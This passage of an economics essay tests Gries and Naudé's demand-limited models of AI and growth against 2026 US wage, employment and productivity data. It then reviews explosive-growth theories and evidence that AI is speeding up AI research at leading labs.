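| 1 times | 1.80 | 1.50 | 50% | 83% | 2.0% |
| 2 times | 2.33 | 1.88 | 25% | 81% | 2.2% |
| 3 times | 2.79 | 2.21 | 5% | 79% | 2.4% |
| 4 times | 3.20 | 2.52 | −13% | 79% | 2.6% |

The last row is impossible because household spending on search cannot be negative. The solution stops making sense once AI reaches about 3.3 times its starting level, when growth is about 2.5%. That is a small improvement in AI for a theory of long-run growth.

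As in the earlier example, the gains depend on households searching less. If they had kept spending half their wages on search when AI doubled, growth would have fallen to 1.9%. The opposite results of the corrected 2018 model and the 2021 model therefore depend on how shoppers behave, which neither paper tests against data.

One way to extend the example is to hold search at zero once it reaches zero. Demand alone would then limit output, much as in the 2018 model. Growth would peak at about 2.5%, fall to 2.4% when AI was four times its starting level, and approach 1.5% as labour's share approached zero. But firms would need fewer human services for production and selling combined than were available, so some people or algorithms would be idle. Gries and Naudé rule this out by assuming that all labour has work.

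### Growth while AI is spreading

The growth rates above apply once the economy has finished adjusting to better AI. The adjustment also changes the level of output, which can affect growth much more for a while.

In the 2021 example, doubling AI raises output by about 25%. If AI took ten years to double, this would add about 2.3 percentage points to annual growth, and the economy would grow by about 4.4% a year, which is fast for a rich country. In the corrected 2018 model, the same doubling lowers output by about 20%. Over ten years, this would more than cancel the growth from new products, and output would shrink by about 0.4% a year.

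Gries and Naudé warn in the 2018 paper that GDP might shrink if AI replaces labour very easily. In their model, this could happen only while the economy is adjusting. Once it has adjusted, its growth rate is a product of positive numbers, so growth can be low but never negative. The same is true of the 2021 model, despite a remark in that paper's conclusion that growth may turn negative.

### How AI could still lower growth in the 2021 model

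Gries and Naudé add two effects to the 2021 model that could make growth fall.

AI might make new products cheaper to launch. The paper mentions that start-up investment fell in this way for computers and information technology. Investment in the model consists entirely of launch costs, so cheaper launches mean less spending and weaker demand. With the first row of the table as the baseline, growth would fall if each 1% improvement in AI reduced launch costs by more than about 0.6%.

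This effect again depends on the assumption that the number of launches does not respond to their cost or return. If lower costs led to enough additional launches, total investment would not fall.

The example also limits how far this effect can go. After AI doubles, a 20% cut in launch costs would reduce search to zero while growth was still above 2.1%, so the solution would stop making sense before growth fell below its starting rate. With a larger sales friction, growth could fall while search remained positive.

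AI might also draw people and money away from inventing new products. For example, a software company might move its engineers from designing a new service, which Gries and Naudé call product innovation, to automating its billing, which they call process innovation. Most AI in their model is process innovation.

AI could more plausibly reduce growth by taking effort away from other inventions, and a modest shift would be enough. If doubling AI lowered the rate of invention by 17%, growth in the example would stay at 2.0%, and any larger reduction would make it fall. The effect is stronger than that of cheaper launches because slower invention reduces growth directly as well as through demand. The paper has no estimate of how much effort AI takes from other inventions, which is an empirical question.

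### What the model implies about explosive growth

Naudé and colleagues argue in the 2024 chapter that limits on demand make explosive growth unlikely. In the three working papers, though, growth stays low mainly because the rate of invention is fixed.

In these papers, growth changes permanently only because they treat the number of products on the market as equal to the number of inventions. Otherwise, growth would eventually return to the rate at which the number of inventions grows, no matter how good AI became or how weak demand was.

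The papers' own growth formulas also leave demand with a fairly small role. In the 2021 model,

growth = (growth at full deployment) × ω^m

where ω is the deployment rate. After AI doubles in the example, ω is 81% and growth is 2.2%, compared with 2.5% if all human services went into production. Weak demand therefore costs the economy about a quarter of a percentage point a year.

If something else raised growth at full deployment to 30%, actual growth would be about 27% at the same deployment rate. For weak demand to reduce growth to 3%, the deployment rate would have to fall to 1%, leaving 99% of human services in selling. Even if *m* were one, so that only demand determined which products reached the market, 90% of human services would have to be in selling.

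Weak demand has a larger effect in the corrected 2018 model, but not large enough to change this conclusion. When *m* is one half, growth falls by half if labour's share drops from 50% to zero. Growth is proportional to the rate of invention. If inventions arrived fifteen times as fast, growth would rise from 2% to 30% with an unchanged labour share, and it would still be 15% if workers earned nothing.

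If AI sped up research, it would also ease the shortage of demand, because each new product requires investment to launch it. Gries and Naudé prove in the 2021 paper that a higher rate of invention increases *H_Q*. In the example, a 1% higher rate raises *H_Q* by about 0.23% and growth by about 0.62%.

The model can support the narrower claim that an economy with weak demand gains less from AI than its technology would allow. It cannot show that explosive growth is unlikely, because the usual theories of explosive growth depend on AI speeding up invention, which the model assumes does not happen.

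### Slow growth and the recent figures

American growth in 2026 was not slow. Mutikani (2026) reports in *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* that GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, revised up from 3.4%. According to the BLS, labour productivity in nonfarm businesses rose at an annual rate of 4.9%, the fastest since the third quarter of 2020. Hours worked did not change, so all of the increase in those businesses' output came from higher productivity.

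A single quarter says little about the trend. Productivity had grown at a rate of only 2.1% in the second quarter, and even the increase over a full year changed between estimates. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* gave the first figure for the year to the third quarter, which the bureau later raised to 2.4%. Its averages over longer periods are more useful:

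| Period | US labour productivity growth per year |
|---|---|
| First quarter of 1947 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.2% |
| Fourth quarter of 2007 to fourth quarter of 2019 | 1.5% |
| Fourth quarter of 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.3% |

American productivity growth has recovered from a weak period and is now close to its long-run average. But total output in nonfarm businesses has grown by 2.7% a year since late 2019, less than a tenth of the 30% threshold for explosive growth.

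The prediction of slow growth matches Europe in the 2010s better. In the 2018 paper, Gries and Naudé reported these growth rates for total output:

| Country | 1970 to 2006 | 2006 to 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 1.9% a year | 1.5% a year |
| United Kingdom | 2.6% a year | 1.3% a year |

Like the American slowdown, these came before firms used AI widely, so they are not evidence that AI caused slow growth. Slower productivity growth also explains only part of the slowdown in output over that period. Gries and Naudé cite Robert Gordon, who attributed almost half of the slowdown to it.

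### How much of American growth is due to AI

The earlier estimates of AI-related spending measure how much building data centres adds to demand. Using AI to produce more per hour adds to supply instead. This supply effect matters for *H*, but it is much harder to measure.

The productivity gains from AI are still largely a forecast. Mutikani writes that economists and policymakers expect spending on AI to produce significant gains.

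Productivity growth has been 0.8 percentage points a year higher since late 2019 than in the previous business cycle, which gives a rough idea of how large AI's contribution could be. AI is unlikely to account for all of this, because the earlier cycle began just before the financial crisis and the later one began three years before ChatGPT. Daron Acemoglu expects AI to contribute less than 2% over ten years, or less than 0.2 points a year. If AI did account for the full 0.8 points, its contribution would be several times his estimate but still tiny compared with explosive growth.

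Manufacturing productivity fell by 0.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the BLS, so the recent gains came from other parts of the economy. Language models mainly help with office work and software, so this pattern is consistent with a contribution from AI. But many other changes could raise productivity in services, and the figures do not separate their effects from AI's.

The 2018 paper also mentions a McKinsey forecast that American productivity would grow by about 2% a year for roughly a decade as AI spread. Growth since 2019 has slightly exceeded that rate. This only weakly supports the forecast, because 2% is close to the average since 1947.

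National figures cannot establish which version of the model is right. In the examples, doubling AI eventually changes growth by only about 0.2 percentage points in either direction, while a single revision changed the third-quarter GDP figure by 0.9 points. But the effects during the adjustment are large enough to notice. If AI has been spreading quickly and taking income from workers, the corrected 2018 model implies very weak or negative growth. The United States has a record-low labour share but average or better productivity growth, which fits the 2021 model more closely.

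Other explanations fit just as well. Owners may be spending some of their gains, and investment in data centres has supported demand. Mutikani also reports that the Federal Reserve was expected to raise interest rates to between 4.00% and 4.25% in December 2026, and that investors were leaning towards expecting another increase in January. So the Fed did not seem to see weak demand as the main limit on American growth.

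## Wages and employment

Naudé and colleagues predict in the 2024 chapter that AI will leave nearly everyone employed. The working papers behind the chapter assume this, so their other claims about workers are mostly about pay.

### Where full employment comes from

The 2020 and 2021 papers take the numbers of ordinary workers and specialists as given and assume that all of them have work. Wages adjust until firms want to hire everyone. Gries and Naudé wrote in 2021 that wages can stagnate "so as to maintain employment levels". The model can therefore explain weak wages. But automation cannot cause unemployment in it, so high employment is not evidence for the model.

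In the model, when AI takes over a task, the workers who did it move at once to the remaining tasks. If the automated tasks employed 10% of ordinary workers, each remaining task takes on about 11% more people. The extra output sells only at a lower price, which holds wages down. The model leaves out the months workers may need to find a job and the years they may need to learn a new occupation.

### More output, but a smaller share of it

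In all three papers, an ordinary worker's wage is

wage = labour's share × national income / number of ordinary workers

Better AI usually raises national income, which pushes wages up. If σ is above one, it also lowers labour's share, which pushes them down. The running example shows both effects for an economy with 100 ordinary workers, where AI doubles and the number of products stays fixed:

| | Before | After AI doubles |
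|---|---|---|
| National income | 800 | 1,000 |
| Labour's share | 50% | 44% |
| Income of ordinary workers | 400 | 439 |
| Income of AI specialists and owners | 200 | 311 |
| Income of financiers | 200 | 250 |
| Wage of an ordinary worker | 4.00 | 4.39 |

Doubling AI raises wages by about 10% and output by 25%, and new products add to both. If the doubling took ten years, output would grow by about 4.4% a year and wages by about 3.1%, including the gains from new products.

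Gries and Naudé warned in 2021 that wages may also stagnate or decline. Their equations imply that only weak demand could cause this. Labour's share always falls by a smaller percentage than human services rise, so wages would go up if output kept pace with human services. In the example, they would then rise by 14% instead of 10%.

With weak demand, AI's effect on wages depends on how many tasks firms automate. In the economy used earlier to calculate growth rates, 1% more AI raises output by about 0.28% and lowers labour's share by 0.17% if the task cutoff stays fixed, so wages rise by about 0.11%. Wages would fall if firms automated enough further tasks to lower labour's share by more than about 0.27%.

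Workers fare much worse in the 2018 model. Once its algebra is corrected, doubling AI lowers output by about 20% and wages by about 30%.

### When workers hold out for higher pay

Only the 2018 paper draws a conclusion about unemployment from its model. In it, Gries and Naudé write that unemployment will grow if AI replaces labour easily and workers try to make their wages grow as fast as GDP.

The paper does not calculate how much unemployment would result, but its wage formula allows an estimate. If workers in the example insisted that wages rise in line with national income, doubling AI would leave about 15% of them without a job. Another doubling would raise this to 32%. These figures do not depend on how fast national income grows, because the wages workers demand rise with it.

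Holding out for a higher wage also fails to protect workers as a group. Those who keep their jobs earn more, but labour's share drops to 42%, compared with 44% if everyone accepted the lower wage. Higher pay makes firms use less labour relative to AI, and with σ above one, workers lose more income from the lost jobs than they gain from the higher wage. Gries and Naudé also mention wages that would keep labour's share constant, but no wage demand could achieve that here.

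### Displacement and new work

Economists call the loss of workers' tasks to machines the displacement effect. Acemoglu and Restrepo named the opposite, the creation of new work for people, the reinstatement effect. In the 2020 paper, Gries and Naudé give an example from the economist Ajay Agrawal and colleagues. Automatic translation on an online trading platform takes work from translators but also increases international trade, which creates jobs for other people.

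The balance between the two effects has varied from place to place. In their 2018 paper, Gries and Naudé review research on industrial robots, a different technology with a longer record. They cite an estimate by Acemoglu and Restrepo that one more robot per 1,000 American workers lowers the ratio of employment to population by 0.37% and wages by 0.25% to 0.5%. A study of six European countries also found lower employment, but one of Germany found no net loss of jobs.

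Gries and Naudé expect weak demand to slow the creation of new work, but their model does not include new tasks, so it cannot show how large the effect would be.

The economist James Bessen has pointed out that automation can even increase employment in the industry that automates. Suppose 100 workers make 1,000 units, and new technology lets each of them make 25% more. If labour is the only cost, wages stay the same and competition passes the saving on to customers, the price falls by 20%. The number of jobs then depends on the elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%:

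| Elasticity of demand | Units sold | Workers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,118 | 89 |
| 1 | 1,250 | 100 |
| 2 | 1,562 | 125 |

In Gries and Naudé's model, σ measures how strongly buyers respond when a task becomes cheaper, so it resembles Bessen's elasticity. A high value protects jobs in Bessen's example but lowers labour's share of income in the model, because different people do the work after automation. Bessen's workers stay and use the new technology, so they benefit when sales grow. In the model, specialists take over the task and receive the income from the extra sales. If ordinary workers ran the AI, strong demand would help them too.

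Freelance work shows both displacement and new demand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study of an online platform where, four months after the release of ChatGPT, the number of writing jobs had fallen by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2%. Earnings fell more than the number of jobs, so writers were probably also paid less per job, as the model predicts when pay is flexible. Other research found that demand for freelance machine learning programming rose by 24%, but this new work mostly goes to people who would be specialists in the model.

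### American jobs and pay in late 2026

The United States has low unemployment and very little job growth. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) gives these figures:

| | November 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 4.5% | 4.0% |
| People unemployed | 7.8 million | 6.9 million |
| People employed | 163.8 million | 163.6 million |
| Share of adults working or looking for work | 62.5% | 61.8% |

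Unemployment fell because fewer people were looking for work. Employment also fell slightly. If the share of adults in the labour force had stayed the same and employment had not changed, the unemployment rate would have been about 5%.

AI is probably not the main reason people left the labour force. Most of the drop came between November 2025 and January 2026, which is very sudden for a technology that spreads gradually. Only 328,000 people said in November 2026 that they had stopped looking for work because they believed there were no jobs for them.

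US employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, after adding an average of 67,000 a month over the previous year. Slow hiring may reflect a limited supply of workers rather than weak demand for them. Economist Dean Baker told Xinhua that with almost no net immigration, the recent average of 47,000 new jobs a month is enough to keep unemployment from rising (*U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November*, 2026). *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) quotes another economist, Carl Weinberg, who thinks the economy is "at or very near full employment" and has few idle people left to hire.

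Pay has been weaker than employment. Average hourly earnings rose by 3.0% in the year to November, and Rainey puts inflation over roughly the same period at 3.7%, so real hourly earnings fell by about 0.7%. Pay including benefits rose by 0.7% after inflation in the year to the third quarter, more slowly than output per hour.

On both measures, wages are falling behind output, as the model predicts for σ above one. The falling labour share reflects the same gap, so it is not separate evidence. High inflation could also explain part of the gap, because employers usually set pay in advance.

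### Young workers in exposed occupations

National averages could hide losses among people whose work AI can do most easily. The best-known evidence is in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025; revised August 2026). The paper uses records from the payroll company ADP, covering millions of American workers, to compare occupations by their exposure to AI, meaning how much of the work AI could do or speed up.

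Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the occupations more exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the less exposed ones. Employment in the more exposed group was about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed group. This gap had been 15% a year earlier, and experienced workers had no comparable gap. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), who summarise these results in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, stress that they found no sign of job losses across the whole economy.

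The gap comes mainly from firms hiring fewer young people, with little change in how many leave. It is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. Where AI mostly assists workers, employment is flat or rising. Young workers have lost ground in occupations that rely on knowledge people can learn from textbooks and written procedures, while experienced workers have gained in occupations that depend on practice.

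Base pay has changed much less than employment. This fits the model, even though wages do all the adjusting in it, because ordinary workers earn the same wage in every task. Automating a task therefore moves people out of it without changing its pay relative to other tasks. The growth of less exposed occupations also fits, since displaced workers in the model find work elsewhere.

The model would be wrong about these young people if many of them could not find other work. The unemployment rate of recent graduates reached 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 percentage points in three years, according to SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford. The rate for graduates aged 25 and over is lower and fell from 2.9% to 2.4% in the year to November 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

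### Why the studies disagree

Some of the studies seem to disagree only because they measure different things. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two national studies, one Danish and one American, that found no clear relationship between AI and total employment. Both can be right even if AI is reducing employment among young people in exposed jobs. If that group made up 3% of all workers, a 19% shortfall in its employment would be about 0.7% of total employment, and less if some of them found other jobs.

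The size of the gap for young workers also depends on the data. In *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Meng and Chen (2026) used two public sources to measure how much young workers' employment in exposed jobs had fallen relative to other jobs, and subtracted the corresponding change for older workers.

| Data | Relative fall in young workers' employment |
|---|---|
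| ADP payroll records | 19% |
| Government records for 21 states, by industry | 16% |
| National household survey, total employment | 12% |
| Same survey, with small and large groups counting equally | 2% |

The last two rows use the same survey but weight it differently. The 12% estimate gives much more weight to occupations with more workers. The 2% estimate gives equal weight to each combination of occupation, state and month, and is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The decline may therefore be concentrated in a few large occupations.

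The ADP sample has its own problems. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that the gap is larger there than in national surveys, mostly because of differences in education, health care and public administration. The gap also shrinks when they account for workers' education. When they allow for changes in each firm's overall hiring, the results point in the same direction but depend more on the choice of method.

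Studies also differ in whether they measure exposure to AI or adoption of it. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* describes the common approach of combining measures of occupations' AI exposure or use with employment records. Researchers using this approach could mistake the effects of any other problem in exposed occupations for effects of AI. Adoption studies look at workplaces that use AI, but they may miss jobs lost at those workplaces' competitors.

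Studies of AI adoption also disagree. Meng and Chen cite Danish research that found no link between adoption and a decline in early careers, and American research that found that firms that had adopted AI hired junior staff more slowly. Another study found that firms using the coding assistant Copilot hired more entry-level software engineers. These results could all be correct if the effect depends on whether a firm uses AI to replace beginners or to make them more productive.

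Timing is a problem for the AI explanation. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) puts the start of the decline before generative AI was widely available, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues also see some earlier differences in trend. In the same kinds of industries, Meng and Chen found relative declines of about 15% after the 2001 recession and 18% after the 2008–09 recession, close to the recent 16%. Whenever firms become cautious, beginners may simply be the first people they stop hiring.

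Two patterns suggest that AI still plays a part. In the earlier recessions, older workers in exposed industries also lost jobs, but recently their employment has held steady or grown. The gap in the ADP data also kept widening long after interest rates peaked, which makes tight credit a less convincing explanation. AI is a plausible cause of part of the decline, but these studies cannot establish how large a part.

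### What would count against the model

The 2020 and 2021 papers describe an economy after wages have had time to adjust, so lasting unemployment would contradict them, but a short recession would not. The 2018 paper is harder to test because it allows for unemployment if workers refuse lower wages.

If wages kept pace with output while AI spread and unemployment stayed low, that would be evidence against the main predictions of all three papers. Labour's share of income would be stable, so the model would not predict weaker demand. Gries and Naudé could reply that σ is below one, but they would then have to give up their explanation of stagnating wages.

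Neither pattern had appeared in the United States by late 2026, but Furman estimates that the AI boom has slightly lowered unemployment, which makes this period an easy test of the model. A harder test will come when the boom fades, especially for the young people who were not hired into exposed occupations. If many of them are still out of work years later, the assumption that wages eventually adjust until everyone has a job will have failed for the group in which AI's effects are easiest to see.

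## AI that does research and the route to explosive growth

Gries and Naudé's model takes the rate of invention as given, so AI cannot speed it up. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Discovery of New Ideas* (2024), Almeida, Naudé and Sequeira cite this demand model as a reason to expect stagnation when AI automates the production of goods. But they add that the prospect of a growth explosion depends on how AI affects the production of ideas. Most theories of explosive growth combine AI's effect on ideas with a simpler mechanism, in which machines replace labour in production.

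### When machines do all the work in production

In an ordinary economy, a firm that keeps buying machines runs short of people to work with them, so each extra machine adds less output. If machines could do everything that workers do, this limit would disappear, because firms could buy machines to do the workers' jobs too. Suppose every $100 of machines produces $40 of output a year and firms spend half of that on more machines. Ignoring wear, the stock of machines and output both grow by 20% a year. Growth stays at 20% because new machines are as productive as the old ones.

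Better technology now raises the growth rate itself. If an invention lets $100 of machines produce $60 a year, reinvesting half gives growth of 30%. In an economy that needs human labour, the same invention would raise output, but growth would eventually return to its earlier rate.

Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in 2023 how cheap such machines would have to be for explosive growth. They assumed that technology stands still and that the economy saves 20% of its output. Growth then reaches 30% a year if an AI system that replaces an average American worker costs about $15,000, which was also their rough estimate of the actual cost at the chip prices of the time. That cost estimate depends on a guess about how much computing the human brain does. If the brain does ten times as much, the system would cost $150,000 and growth would be only about 6%. But chip prices were halving every two and a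 half years, and at that pace the cost would fall to $15,000 in about eight years. The calculation leaves out the cost of robots.

Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically even if AI did no research, while automating research alone might not. Wages could rise or fall, because total income would grow rapidly while workers' share of it shrank rapidly.

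### The ideas production function

An ideas production function is a formula for how quickly research improves technology. A common version is

growth of technology = k × (research effort)^λ × A^(−φ)

where *A* is the level of technology and *k* is a constant. λ measures how much extra effort helps, and it is below one if researchers duplicate each other's work. φ measures how much harder new ideas are to find as technology advances.

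For the American economy, the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated a φ of 3.1. If λ is one, each 1% improvement in technology then slows further progress by about 3% unless research effort rises by 3.1%. Research effort therefore has to keep growing just to hold the growth rate steady. In the long run,

growth of technology = (λ/φ) × growth of research effort

As long as people do the research, research effort cannot indefinitely grow faster than the population. If the population grows 1% a year, technology would eventually improve by only about 0.3% a year.

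### When growth accelerates without limit

If AI does the research, better technology also means more research effort. The simplest case is AI that works only on improving itself, with a fixed number of computers. Research effort is then proportional to *A*, and the formula becomes

growth of technology = k × A^(λ−φ)

Growth speeds up if λ is greater than φ, slows down if λ is smaller and stays constant if the two are equal. The next table shows one case on each side of this threshold. In both, λ is one and AI initially improves by 10% a year.

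| Level of AI | φ = 0.5 | φ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% a year at the start | 10% a year at the start |
| 4 | 20% a year after 10 years | 5% a year after 20 years |
| 16 | 40% a year after 15 years | 2.5% a year after 60 years |
| 64 | 80% a year after 17.5 years | 1.25% a year after 140 years |

When φ is 0.5, each quadrupling takes half as long as the one before, so the formula gives an infinite level of AI after 20 years, which economists call a singularity. In practice, some limit outside the formula, such as the supply of energy, would end the acceleration. When φ is 1.5, AI keeps improving itself forever but more and more slowly, so AI that improves AI is not enough for an explosion.

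In the economy as a whole, reinvestment adds a second feedback loop. Let output be A × K^β, where *K* is the stock of machines and β measures how strongly output responds to more of them. Suppose firms double both their machines and their research effort. The machines multiply output by 2^β. The research can keep technology growing at its old rate at a level 2^(λ/φ) times as high, because there the extra effort just offsets the extra difficulty. Together they multiply output by 2^(β+λ/φ). If output more than doubles, it can pay for an even larger increase in machines and research, so growth accelerates when

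β + λ/φ > 1

Bloom and colleagues' estimate implies that λ/φ is about 0.32. If β is one, doubling the inputs raises output 2.5 times, and growth accelerates. If β is 0.5, perhaps because land is scarce, output rises only 1.8 times, and growth fades. Growth accelerates only if β is above 0.68. Explosive growth is therefore possible even if ideas become much harder to find, as long as output rises nearly in proportion to the number of machines.

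### Objections to explosive growth

Erdil and Besiroglu base their case for explosive growth on this threshold, on the falling cost of digital workers, and on the argument that even a one-time increase in output counts as explosive if it happens quickly. In one of their examples, cheap automation of 90% of tasks eventually raises output a hundredfold. If that took less than about 18 years, growth would average more than 30% a year.

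They also judged how likely each of nine objections was to prevent explosive growth:

| Objection | Chance of preventing explosive growth |
|---|---|
| Regulation restricts AI | Unlikely |
| Land, energy or other inputs run short | Unlikely |
| AI takes over tasks too slowly | Unlikely |
| AI is too hard to control for firms to use it widely | Unlikely |
| Official statistics miss the growth | Unlikely |
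| Research is harder than expected | Very unlikely |
| People prefer goods and services from other people | Very unlikely |
| Earlier technologies did not speed up growth | Very unlikely |
| The laws of physics limit output | Very unlikely |

On regulation, they point out that from the 1780s to the 1840s England banned exports of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers to keep its industrial technology at home. Smugglers defeated the ban. But this only shows that a country has trouble keeping a profitable technology to itself. Rules that require a human judge or doctor are easier to enforce, and they could keep AI out of part of the economy for a long time.

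Erdil and Besiroglu argue that land and energy do limit output, but that the economy is still far from those limits. People have built on about 1.5% of habitable land, and the sunlight that reaches the Earth carries roughly a thousand times as much energy as people use. Output could grow about a hundredfold within these limits even if each unit of output needed as much land and energy as it does today.

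They conclude that if general AI arrives this century, explosive growth this century is about as likely as not, and that a probability below 20% would be unreasonably low. These are personal judgements that depend on models of an economy nobody has observed. They also concern AI that can do most or all human work, so they do not contradict Naudé and colleagues' claim about narrow AI.

### How much work AI has to automate

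Newer research challenges that claim more directly by suggesting that partial automation could be enough. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which progress in one field speeds up research in others. For example, better chips let AI companies run more experiments, and better AI helps engineers design chips. Higher output also pays for more computers and research. Growth becomes explosive if these feedback loops together are stronger than the diminishing returns to research.

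In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column about the paper, Davidson and colleagues calculate that AI would have to automate only 13% of tasks to cause explosive growth, if it automated the same share in every sector. Automating 8% would double the long-run growth rate. The most valuable tasks to automate are in hardware research, where returns have diminished much less than elsewhere. Automating a task there contributes about ten times as much to explosive growth as automating one in the production of final goods.

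A simpler formula by the economist Charles Jones, which Almeida and colleagues discuss, shows why the effect builds up so suddenly:

growth of technology = population growth / (d − a)

Here *d* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find and *a* is the automated share of research. If the population grows by 1% a year and *d* is 0.66, technology grows by 1.5% a year without automation, 6.3% when AI does half of the research and 16.7% when it does 60%. Growth increases without limit as automation approaches 66%. Davidson and colleagues get a lower threshold because their model has several loops that reinforce one another.

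They also simulate an economy in which AI does all software research and 5% of tasks in other sectors. That economy reaches a singularity within six years. *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate*, from Forethought, the research organisation where Davidson works, gives rough odds that each loop alone could sustain accelerating AI progress: 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production.

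An economy where AI does 13% of the tasks still relies on people for the rest, so if Davidson and colleagues are right, explosive growth is possible even with narrow AI.

However, the 13% figure is not a forecast. It assumes an elasticity of substitution of one between tasks, so enough output from automated tasks can always make up for slow progress in the others. Davidson and colleagues think that tasks only people can do are an important obstacle in reality, but they show that AI could overcome this obstacle by taking over new tasks fast enough. Just above the threshold, growth could still take many decades to become dramatic.

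### Three ways AI could help researchers

Almeida and colleagues conclude instead that a growth explosion is not imminent. They try three ways of adding AI to the ideas production function, all of which keep human researchers.

In one version, AI helps many researchers work together productively, for instance by ruling out dead ends. Growth then explodes if the number of researchers keeps rising and collapses if it keeps falling, so the outcome depends on population. In another version, AI helps researchers find and combine existing ideas. New ideas would stop getting harder to find once the stock of AI knowledge was about 2.7 times that of general knowledge. Almeida and colleagues start their simulation with a ratio of about 0.025, so AI knowledge would have to grow more than a hundredfold relative to general knowledge.

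The most informative version has two ideas production functions, one for general technology and one for AI. AI multiplies the effort of researchers in general technology, and general technology multiplies the effort of AI researchers. If φ measures how quickly general ideas get harder to find and θ does the same for AI, growth settles down when

φ × θ > λ × λ

1% more AI supports λ/φ percent more general technology, which in turn supports (λ/φ) × (λ/θ) percent more AI. If the resulting increase in AI is less than 1%, each round of improvement is smaller than the last.

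For the United States, Almeida and colleagues set φ at 3.1, θ at 0.4 and λ at 0.8. The left side of the condition is then 1.24 and the right side 0.64, so growth settles at a steady rate. If the number of researchers grows by 1% a year, general technology improves by 1.6% a year and AI by 5.2%. If the number falls by 1% a year, both stocks of knowledge shrink at those rates.

They get explosive growth when they make θ negative, which means that each advance in AI makes the next one easier. With a θ of −0.4, growth can accelerate even while the number of researchers falls. They consider such values unlikely, but θ does not have to be negative. The results change a great deal if AI ideas merely get harder to find more slowly:

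| θ | Growth of general technology | Growth of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.6% a year | 5.2% a year |
| 0.3 | 3.0% a year | 10.8% a year |
| 0.25 | 6.2% a year | 23.1% a year |
| 0.2 | accelerates without limit | accelerates without limit |

The value of 0.4 comes from research on semiconductors, used as a proxy for AI algorithms. Davidson and colleagues use 0.2 for computer hardware, which would put the economy in Almeida and colleagues' model just past the threshold. The conclusion that explosive growth needs unlikely values is therefore fragile.

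Other estimates make an explosion look much less likely. Almeida and colleagues also try a λ of 0.1, at which doubling the number of researchers speeds up research by only 7%. The model is then far from the threshold for explosive growth, and growth settles down, even though ideas get harder to find much more slowly than in the first calibration.

The model's largest omission is reinvestment, because higher output does not pay for more computers or research. The model also assumes that AI can assist researchers but not replace them. Almeida and colleagues leave capital and consumer demand to future work. Their results show that AI assistance for a limited number of scientists may not cause explosive growth, but they do not cover AI that does the research itself.

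### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

Recursive self-improvement means AI helping to build better AI. The most detailed evidence comes from METR, which examined internal data at Anthropic for eleven weeks and interviewed its staff. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

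The estimate relies mainly on an index of benchmark scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the figure from 1.9 to 1.4. METR suggests this gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

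METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up. If progress is now twice as fast as before, it would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI. Outsiders cannot check this guess well, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also warns that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations.

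Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October 2026, reported no significant speed-up. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). In an interview a month later, the lab's chief executive credited recursive self-improvement for Gemini's recovery, according to DeepTech's *Gemini为什么突然又行了？* (2026). The October finding deserves more weight because it relied on a measured index of capability, whereas a chief executive has reasons to talk up a recovery. But that finding may already have been out of date when the interview took place.

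OpenAI's evidence is about pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. In November 2026 the company published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which includes its record of pretraining loss, a measure of how badly models predict text they have not seen. METR calculated that the loss had fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as from 2022 through 2025. This is striking because progress on this measure normally gets harder. But the record does not show how much AI contributed, since more computing power or better ideas from people would also lower the loss.

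AI has probably sped up AI research in at least one leading company. This speedup is consistent with either column of the earlier table on self-improving AI. If AI doubled research effort once, the pace of progress would double at first and then slow again as ideas became harder to find. In an explosion, each improvement in AI would make the next one come faster.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, sees reason to expect the second outcome because METR observed no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration. But one year of faster progress is too little evidence to tell which outcome will follow. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that models' research abilities are becoming harder to measure, so later measurements may not easily settle the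 question.

### From faster AI progress to faster economic growth

Doubling the rate at which AI improves does not necessarily double economic growth. In Gries and Naudé's 2021 model, the effect of better AI depends on the share of income from human services that goes to specialists. If that share is 5% and AI improves by 20% a year, human services grow by about 1% a year. Doubling the pace to 40% adds only about one percentage point. The effect would increase if AI took over more tasks and accounted for a larger share of income.

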